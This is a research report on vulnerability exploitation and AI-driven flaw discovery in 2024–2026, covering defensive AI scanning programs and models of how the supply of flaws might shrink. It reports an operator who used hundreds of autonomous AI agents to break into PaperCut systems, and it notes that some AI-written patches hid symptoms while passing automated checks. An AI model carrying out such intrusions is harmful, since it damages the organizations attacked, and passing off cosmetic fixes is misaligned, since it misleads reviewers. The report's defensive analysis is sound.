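Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, is less reassuring. Markovic reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by two-thirds. The number that Google rates "High Risk" rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in those eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Monthly disclosures doubled over the same period, from 5,045 to 10,740. Even so, attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

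Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had patches, and suggest the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements. By their figures, zero-days also rose, from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. That would make roughly 88 of the 141 flaws zero-days and leave 53 with patches. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, which leaves 37 patched flaws that year. On these rough numbers, the monthly rate doubled for patched flaws and rose by nearly half for zero-days. Because zero-days started from a higher level, both groups grew by about the same number of flaws per month.

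Charrier and colleagues found 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and described the annual total as settling between 60 and 100. At the early 2026 pace of eleven a month, that year's total would be about 130, well above that range.

Google and VulnCheck disagree partly because they count different things. Google's list grew by about 18 flaws a month and VulnCheck's by more than 80, so the WordPress plugin flaws on VulnCheck's list could easily hide a rise in serious attacks on business software. Google's data also include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month.

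The two datasets agree better on patched flaws than their headlines suggest. In VulnCheck's table, attackers first used 80 flaws 1 to 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in just half of 2026. That is nearly double the pace, in the weeks when an attacker would be working from a fresh patch or announcement. The total for early exploitation looked steady because fewer attacks came on or before publication. The datasets conflict on zero-days. Google counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE record, but that difference may not be enough to explain the conflict.

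The evidence so far fits a moderate increase in quick attacks on newly published flaws, but not a doubling like the one in disclosures. Three cases from 2026 show what such totals leave out.

### The AI-built zero-day

In May 2026, Google announced a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. The Next Web describes the flaw as a logic error: the code accepted something it should have checked, but conventional scanners missed this because the code worked as its programmers intended. The exploit belonged to a criminal group with a record of mass attacks. Google worked with the software's vendor on disclosure and doesn't believe the group used Google's Gemini model.

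The Next Web writes that Google's discovery prevented a planned mass attack. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* stays closer to Google's own wording, that the discovery may have prevented it. If the attack never happened, the case has no time-to-exploit to include in a mean or median, so those figures leave out defenders' best results. One case is also far too few to estimate how many zero-days attackers now find with AI, and attackers have no reason to reveal their tools.

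### PaperCut

PaperCut makes print-management software that many schools use. On 27 August 2026 it warned customers that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in its NG and MF products. The first emergency patch followed within a day, so the flaws were zero-days for the earliest attackers. A separate operator, probably a Russian speaker, started only after the patch and used hundreds of AI agents. GreyNoise, a company whose sensors record attack traffic, reconstructed that campaign almost minute by minute. The table combines GreyNoise's timeline with PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), with Australian times converted.

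| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patch |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator sets up an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software, before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The operator has administrator rights over that organization's whole network |
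| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents start the mass campaign and enter 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | The total has passed 223 PaperCut systems |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise recorded |

Owners had about four days between the patch and the first break-in of this campaign, but the operator spent just under four hours of that time working on PaperCut. An operator who started when the patch came out and worked at the same speed could have broken in that evening. It might have taken somewhat longer, because less public information about the flaws was available then than on 31 August.

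The case also shows that a standard patching deadline may help little. Garrity cites a directive from CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency, that calls for patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. CISA added the PaperCut flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 31 August, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*. An owner who waited for that listing and then took three days would have patched after the campaign's last recorded break-in.

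The agents used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model write and run code. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*). Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files that the operator had left on an open web server. These included notes on finished work, failures and next steps, so that a later session could pick up where the last one stopped. Blackpoint saw no novel technique in the attack and thought AI mainly reduced the human labor of debugging, sorting and retrying across hundreds of targets.

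Basic defenses still limited the damage. The operator gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organizations, and at some of them the agents relied on Windows flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped at least one attack. But GreyNoise found that the operator hadn't followed up on every break-in, so the agents may have been able to take over more than 12 networks.

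### Counting PaperCut's victims

Figures for the campaign range from 12 to more than 500 because they refer to different things. GreyNoise counted at least 440 PaperCut installations that the agents broke into. It traced most of them to 395 organizations in 48 countries, some with more than one installation, and couldn't identify the owners of the rest. The agents stole passwords or other credentials from 280 of the installations.

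The 204 education victims that SC Media describes as organizations are installations, since GreyNoise's breakdown by sector adds up to 440. The number of schools and universities is probably a little lower. The 98 victims in the United States are also installations, so the number of organizations there is probably a little lower too.

Blackpoint's figure of more than 500 is the size of the target list, which held 517 systems on 1 September. Blackpoint also found a log of 291 failures from that day, but subtracting 291 from 517 wouldn't give the number of victims, because 60 of the failures were still intrusions in which the agents ran commands on the system before failing at a later step.

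A later analysis, *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, describes victims in more than 45 countries. It may concern the same operator, so adding its victims to GreyNoise's could count many of them twice. PaperCut gives no total and hasn't verified GreyNoise's technical findings. The best estimate for this campaign is therefore at least 440 installations at 395 or more organizations, excluding victims of the attackers who struck before the patch.

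### PHP2Shell

Like PaperCut's flaws, the PHP flaws of October 2026 were targeted before disclosure, and Amazon saw an exploitation attempt four days ahead of it. What followed was very different from PaperCut. A week after the patch, the only known break-ins were to 24 firewalls and one researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers.

Amazon's sighting came about three days before rumors of the flaws began to circulate, so the public leak can't explain it. Someone had either found the flaw independently or learned of it privately. But the rumors could have led to more early attacks. An attacker whose AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough description, as Madhavapeddy's did, would have had about a day's lead over the patch. In the statistics, an attack that began with such a hint would look the same as one by someone who had discovered a zero-day independently.

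Both PaperCut and PHP2Shell are counted as having a negative time to exploit, yet PaperCut led to hundreds of known break-ins after the patch, while PHP2Shell led to a few dozen in the first week, even though it affected far more widely used software. One likely reason is the type of flaw. PaperCut's software failed to check who was sending it commands, and an exploit for that kind of flaw tends to work the same way on every server. The PHP flaws were memory errors, and attackers often have to adapt exploits for those to each version and machine. Rapid patching and owners taking their sites offline probably also limited the PHP2Shell break-ins.

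The difference may also partly reflect what investigators could see. The PaperCut operator left working files on an open server, where Blackpoint could read the target lists and failure logs. An attacker who used the PHP flaws more carefully would have left no such record, and some of those break-ins may be discovered only months later.

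## Defenders' use of AI to find flaws, 2024 to 2026

The attacks on PaperCut and PHP used flaws that developers had not found, or had not fixed in time. Since 2024 defenders have used AI to try to find such flaws before attackers do, and by autumn 2026 the largest programs were reporting thousands of finds. The programs count different things, though, so their totals are hard to compare.

### How a discovery system works

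A single model told to find security flaws in a large program will report many that aren't real and miss whole parts of the code. Zou (2026), in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, gives this as the reason why Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built its system NOVA around a harness, meaning software that divides the work into steps and checks the results. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a similar design for MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialized AI agents. Both systems go through roughly these steps:

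1. Map the code. The system reads the source code and the history of changes, and marks the places where input from outside enters.
2. Choose targets. It looks for operations that could do harm, such as opening a file or running a command, and for routes that lead to them from outside input.
3. Form a hypothesis. An agent examines a route and describes a suspected flaw, with evidence. In MDASH, other agents then argue for and against it, and the suspicion gains weight if they can't refute it.
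4. Trigger the fault. An agent writes an input that should set off the flaw, called a proof of concept, and runs the program on it.
5. Confirm it. The system repeats the test in a clean environment, so that nothing left over from earlier attempts affects the result.
6. Remove duplicates. It groups reports that share a cause. MDASH does this before it tries to trigger the fault.

One of the Windows flaws MDASH found shows what the reasoning steps add. A function released its reference to a piece of memory and then used that memory again. Several branches and checks separated the two actions, so neither looked wrong on its own. The best clue was code elsewhere in Windows that performed the same operation in the right order.

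Older tools work without reasoning about the code. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see if any make it crash. Many newer systems combine a fuzzer with an AI model, which writes inputs in the right format for the fuzzer to vary.

### Why logic errors are harder to confirm

A reproducible crash makes a suspected flaw easy to confirm. Testers run the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it when it misuses memory, and anyone can repeat the test with the same input. An AI system can therefore try thousands of hypotheses and discard the ones that fail without asking a person. The crash shows that the fault is real, but not how much an attacker could do with it.

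A logic error leaves a program running but makes it do something its owner never wanted, such as showing one customer another customer's invoice. Recognizing the error requires knowing who may see which invoice, and that rule may not be written down anywhere. Logic errors make up much of what AI now finds. In Zou's results, only 8% of the flaws were kinds that fuzzers handle well, such as memory errors and exhausted resources. Many of the rest were failures to check a user's permissions or to restrict which files a program could access.

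Testers can also look for flaws by comparing programs instead of waiting for a crash. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits ran several implementations of the same protocol on the same inputs and looked for differences. OpenAI's coding agent wrote the connecting code, which cut weeks or months of work to days. Experts then reviewed the differences, because a difference alone doesn't show which program is wrong or whether the mistake matters for security. The engineers also tested programs against their published specifications. In December 2026 Anthropic reported on four methods of its own for detecting logic errors, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). The methods found unknown flaws in macOS, a part of Linux and the Rust compiler.

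Even when a crash would prove that a flaw is real, causing one is often the hardest step. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, a system receives the code and a short description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that an improved version of MDASH failed on 52 of the tasks. It overlooked the flaw in eight cases and wrongly dismissed it in ten. In the other 34, it couldn't build an input that worked, often because the program accepted only complicated files such as fonts or PDFs.

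### Google's Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, announced an AI agent called Big Sleep in 2024. It had found its first flaw in real software by November of that year, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other types of flaws, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

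In 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google Cloud credits the find to both Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence, so the case doesn't show that the agent would have found the flaw without a lead. A later Google agent found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 13 years and allowed an escape from Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that confines malicious web pages (TelecomTalk). These cases show that an AI agent can find serious flaws in heavily tested code, but not how often it does so or at what cost.

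### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, gives much better measurements because the organizers knew about most of the flaws in advance. They planted 63 in real open-source projects written in C and Java. In the summer 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit.

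In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified. Some older accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

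DARPA reports an average cost of $152 per task and an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The cost per task is much lower than the cost per distinct flaw because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every scored submission as a task, including proofs, patches and verdicts on other tools' reports, and counts each team's submissions separately. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw found, though some of the money also went on patches and on finding real flaws. One system working alone would probably cost less per flaw, because it wouldn't duplicate the work of six others, but it would find fewer flaws.

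The most detailed analysis of the contest is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which compares the teams' systems with an ordinary fuzzer run on the same projects. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including three-quarters of those in C but only 17% of those in Java. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, mostly thanks to language models, but missed some easy ones because several systems broke down partway through the contest. *SoK* concludes that a system that just applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

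The patches were less dependable than the discoveries, because a crash can prove that a flaw exists, but a patch can stop the crash without removing the flaw. The researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent running a model from early 2025, a proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. Of 53 patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run instead of correcting what made it endless. Among the five highest-scoring teams, accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

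The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches in August 2025, and *SoK* later counted 25 flaws in ten projects and 12 patches. All seven systems were due to become free to use and modify, and by 2026 defenders were running them at far lower cost than Anthropic's Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, is a harder test because experts have searched its code for more than two decades. Within one week of August 2025, a system built by the security company AISLE found three of the four flaws disclosed in OpenSSL's next security release and proposed the fixes that OpenSSL used. AISLE then found all 12 flaws disclosed in the January 2026 release, some of them decades old, and five of the seven in the April release. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers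 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed across the three releases and wrote the fixes that shipped for 10 of them.

OpenSSL's public record supports the claim, with small qualifications. For one of the January flaws, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists a finder from another company alongside two AISLE researchers, and credits the fix to Tomáš Mráz, who works on OpenSSL. OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve January flaws low severity, one moderate and one high (HackingPassion). The security expert Bruce Schneier still treated the work as a model for AI security research, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

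### Companies scanning their own code

The number of flaws found rose sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. In the first month these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff judged the false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

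Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing the same model. It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The better model probably explains much of the increase, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Palo Alto Networks used models from Anthropic and OpenAI on its own products and found 75 flaws, more than seven times its usual monthly number (Axios, *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, 2026). About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, according to Digital Today, and the results depended heavily on the background information staff supplied. The company also found that some flaws too small to disclose individually were dangerous in combination, a risk that counting flaws by their individual ratings will miss.

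In May 2026 Microsoft announced 16 Windows flaws that its engineers had found with MDASH, four of them critical. A later monthly release included ten more, eight of which scored as high or critical on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's ten-point severity scale. To test how much MDASH misses, Microsoft ran it on an unpublished driver containing 21 planted flaws, and it found all of them with no false alarms. On old versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 96% of the 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other.

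The test on the driver is small, but no model could have seen the code in training. The test on old versions may overstate the system's ability, because its builders designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. Microsoft cautions that the result doesn't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This figure seems to cover every level of severity, unlike the 10,000 from the first month, so the two aren't directly comparable. Most of the 129,000 can't yet be public. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that finders worldwide had published just over 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, already more than double the total for 2025.

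A month later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a far smaller number, a count by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity of 217 fixed flaws after seven months. That can't be every flaw fixed with Anthropic's model, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Garrity may have relied on public records that credit the project. Such records would leave out many repairs that a company like Cloudflare makes on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. Dividing 217 by 129,000 would therefore not give a meaningful repair rate, and the true rate is unknown.

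### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, mostly searches other developers' software for flaws. By June 2026 its researchers had confirmed 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. In the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, they had flagged hundreds of issues and built 24 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. They also reported more than ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser after about a week's work, and five in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

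There is unusually good evidence that finding one Firefox flaw mattered. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards researchers for breaking into popular products. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the event. The patch apparently disabled exploits that skilled researchers had ready.

Later results are larger. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, lists more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel and three critical flaws in a popular database, with disclosure and repair still under way. In November, OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws and 948 Linux exploits, compared with 24 exploits of the same kind in June (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). Those 948 exploits may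 rely on fewer flaws, because one flaw can support several exploits.

OpenAI also sells a scanner, Codex Security, that companies run on their own code. It had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed. The count from people is more reliable, because a finding can disappear from a scan when someone deletes or moves the code.

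### Palo Alto Networks' NOVA

NOVA searched the most projects of any of these programs with published details. In two months it scanned 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 confirmed flaws, 85 of which matched public records. For comparison, Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz helped find and fix about 10,000 flaws from 2016 to 2023, but Zou does not say how many of NOVA's were fixed.

The flaws were concentrated in a few projects. Of the 3,915 projects scanned, 3,833 were in Go and JavaScript. These were mostly small packages and averaged fewer than two flaws each. The other 82 projects, 2% of the total, averaged almost 100 each and accounted for 57% of the flaws, so their teams would have to handle more than half of the repairs.

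A flaw counts as "confirmed" here if NOVA reproduced it in a clean environment and the result passed a final human review, whether or not the project's maintainers agreed. The severity figures depend on the version of CVSS used, with 29% of the flaws rated high or critical under version 3.1 and 40% under version 4.0.

### Comparing the results

The table sets the clearest results side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

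| Finder | Whose code | Confirmed flaws | High or critical | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge teams, real flaws only | Others' | 25 | — | Patches for 12 |
| AISLE | OpenSSL's | 20 | 1 of the 12 in January | All 20 |
| Cloudflare | Its own | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | — |
| Mozilla | Its own | 271 | — | All 271 |
| Microsoft, two releases | Its own | 26 | At least 12 | All 26 |
| OpenAI, FreeBSD only | Others' | 34 | — | — |
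| Palo Alto Networks' NOVA | Others' | 14,090 | 29% (CVSS 3.1) | — |

Well-staffed companies that scan their own code have the best record of fixing the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that customers using its scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can fix its own code directly, while an outside finder must usually go through coordinated disclosure and wait for a volunteer to make the fix.

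Owners also have an advantage before the repair begins. They know what the software is supposed to do, information that an AI system lacks when it looks for logic errors. They can already build and test the program, whereas several entries in the AI Cyber Challenge failed because of unfamiliar build systems. Microsoft's engineers gave MDASH the file format of one Windows component through an add-on that few outsiders could have written, and they credit the add-on with part of the system's 96% score on that component.

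Staffing matters too. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. At Microsoft, by contrast, every finding has an owner and a monthly release for the fix.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to outsiders. Microsoft announced its 26 flaws as part of its patch releases, so all of them have fixes, but it may have found others that it has not yet fixed. Cloudflare published how many flaws it found but not how many it fixed.

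Outsiders can also get flaws fixed when maintainers are able to handle their reports. Google fixed three of the five V8 flaws OpenAI found within days of a programmer introducing them, because Chrome has a large security team to handle reports. AISLE succeeded with a much smaller project by sending about 20 proven flaws over eight months and writing half of the fixes itself. NOVA also drafts a patch for each flaw, but someone still has to review more than 14,000 of them.

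## Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

Defenders' AI tools now report thousands of flaws, but nobody knows how many are left. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes one of a limited number that attackers could have used, and the danger should fade as defenders work through old code. If flaws are dense, attackers who lose one soon find another, and software may stay about as easy to break into as it is now.

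*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense that, as with fractions, there is always another between any two. For someone maintaining a program, flaws are effectively dense if there are far more of them than people can find and fix in several years.

A method from wildlife biology can be used to estimate how many flaws a program contains, including those not yet found. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The security researcher Dan Geer applied this method to software about ten years ago, according to SC Media's *3 ways to close cybersecurity's remediation gap*. Two teams search the same program separately. If they find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.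 For teams that find 60 and 50 flaws, the estimate is 300 if they have 10 in common, but only 75 if they have 40 in common. The estimate is too low if the teams use similar tools, because both will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

### Does discovery slow down?

A shrinking supply should also make discoveries of new flaws rarer over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, and mostly didn't find one. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant fall in the discovery rate. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and the discovery rate clearly fell only for the 1999 group. But with 39 to 111 flaws per operating system, the tests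 could easily have missed a slow decline.

Rescorla used these results to question whether researchers should report flaws at all. Publishing a flaw and its fix sets off attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. Staying silent avoids that cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

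p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%. Rescorla's fitted curves had half-lives ranging from ten months, which implies a 56% chance of rediscovery within one year, to three and a half years, which implies 18%. Both are below 80%, although the chance keeps growing as long as people use the software.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, and traced each flaw to the version of the source code that introduced it. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The only one of seven statistical models that fitted acceptably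 estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42.

Even in OpenBSD, the supply shrank slowly. Half of the old flaws reported took more than two and a half years to surface. The researchers also had no record of how hard people were looking for flaws, so a loss of interest in old code could have produced the same decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

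### What a secret stockpile showed

Public reports reveal little about which flaws attackers hold. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, but a quarter lasted a year and a half or less.

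These figures are hard to reconcile, because losing a quarter in 18 months works out to about 17% a year, three times the 5.76%. The age of the flaws may explain part of the difference, because those that became public often did so within a year of discovery, while the stockpile also held many older ones. People in the trade also disputed the long lifetimes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three.

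Low overlap is compatible with both views of the supply because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, flaws may be so dense that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few others ever reach them. The data also cover only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry more about rivals who find the same flaw and keep it secret.

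### When both sides use the same models

Ablon and Bogart suspected that the overlap was low because exploit developers and public researchers looked for different flaws with different techniques. AI makes their techniques more alike, since anyone can point the same few models at the same source code. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported versions of the PHP flaw within two weeks. Stenberg leads curl's development, a data transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he assumes that if Anthropic's scanner had not reported a batch of suspected flaws in November 2026, someone else probably would have.

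As early as 2004, in a mailing-list exchange about Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experience showed the bugs different people find are strongly correlated. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Each fix is more valuable when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. At RAND's yearly rate of overlap, fixing 100 flaws stops outsiders from finding about six of them over the next year. If AI raised the overlap to 50%, fixing 100 flaws would stop them from finding 50. More overlap also makes delay more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to already know about a flaw that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

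In Rescorla's inequality, a higher *p* strengthens the case for reporting. But AI also helps attackers turn patches into exploits, which raises C_pub and therefore the *p* needed to justify reporting. So reporting is most worthwhile for software that updates itself. No one knows how much the overlap has risen, because attackers don't publish what they find.

### More searching can help attackers first

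Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show how the same growth in searching could first help attackers and later help defenders. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days in attackers' hands is

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

for *A* and *D* up to *N*. Attackers find *A* flaws, and the fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* is the share that defenders have missed. The table shows the result for 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

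| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days held by attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so better tools for everyone give attackers more flaws to exploit. Once defenders have found half the flaws, further searching mostly leads attackers to flaws that defenders already know. If defenders find twice as many flaws as attackers, the peak number of zero-days available to attackers drops from 25 to 12.5, but it still occurs when defenders have found half the flaws.

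The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws, and that nobody adds new flaws. The first assumption is becoming less realistic, which helps defenders. If each side finds ten flaws and five are the same, attackers hold five zero-days instead of nine. Returns on effort probably diminish, because searchers find the easy flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that this doesn't change the basic pattern, but it could make finding the last flaws too expensive for a small project.

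The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) restates the result more strictly, so that attackers can use any flaw that defenders have not both identified and fixed. The difference is large when there is a backlog. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but defenders have fixed only 30, attackers have about 63 to use instead of nine. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that a fast cleanup can make the transition rougher even if it favors defense in the long run, because each published fix also exposes users who haven't installed it.

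The most doubtful assumption is that *N* is fixed. Programmers keep adding flaws, and a better model may find old ones that earlier tools could not. In practice, *N* is the number of flaws that current tools can find.

### Repeated scans of curl and Firefox

Curl has the best public record of repeated AI searches of the same code. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Then, in May 2026, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 176,000 lines of code. It reported five vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. It also found about 20 ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that finding new problems was slowly getting harder.

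The rest of the year showed much less sign of depletion. By late May curl had a record 12 confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, with half the release cycle still to go, and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. A later AISLE audit led to 24 published vulnerabilities. In September a researcher at Anthropic found a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine. Curl's team rated the flaw high severity. As of May, the team had last given that rating in October 2023.

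By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to May. Unless most of the flaws found later were in new code, the Mythos scan had missed dozens.

Anthropic's scanner reported another 45 suspected vulnerabilities in November. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The count was low partly because the project had tightened its definition of a vulnerability.

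Most of what AI finds in curl is minor. Stenberg describes reports that rely on odd combinations of options no real program would use, and he considers the number of such combinations almost infinite. So minor flaws in curl look dense and serious ones look sparse. That would be good news for curl's users, although Palo Alto Networks found that some minor flaws in its own products were dangerous when combined.

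Curl's results also cast doubt on the older estimates. The 81 flaws amount to about 460 per million lines of code in less than a year. Ozment and Schechter counted 8.6 per million lines in OpenBSD's oldest code over seven and a half years. They sometimes grouped related flaws, and curl counts very minor ones, but those differences alone can't easily explain a gap of about 50 times. Much of the gap probably comes from how hard people, and now AI tools, have looked. The estimate that people had found two-thirds of OpenBSD's old flaws may cover only the flaws that the methods of 2005 could find.

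Other projects don't show a clear decline either. After Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported 81 more that were previously unknown. The number of flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL rose and then fell over three releases. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for its customers, argues in SC Media that the steady discovery of new flaws shows that they are dense.

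A steady flow of newly found flaws could also come from better tools. A clean test of depletion would rerun the same model, with the same budget, on unchanged code, and none of these cases does that. If each new generation of models can find more old flaws, defenders have to work through a new batch every time, ideally before attackers get an equivalent model. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models, so defenders have roughly that long for each batch.

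### New flaws in new code

The supply can shrink only if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them, a condition that the replenishing-pool equation later makes exact. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws came in with code added after the first version. The number of flaws per million lines ranged from zero to 33 across versions, and the highest figure belonged to a version that added encryption and key-exchange software. Across the eight versions with enough history, Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of new code and the number of flaws in it, so the number of new lines is a poor guide to how many flaws a release adds.

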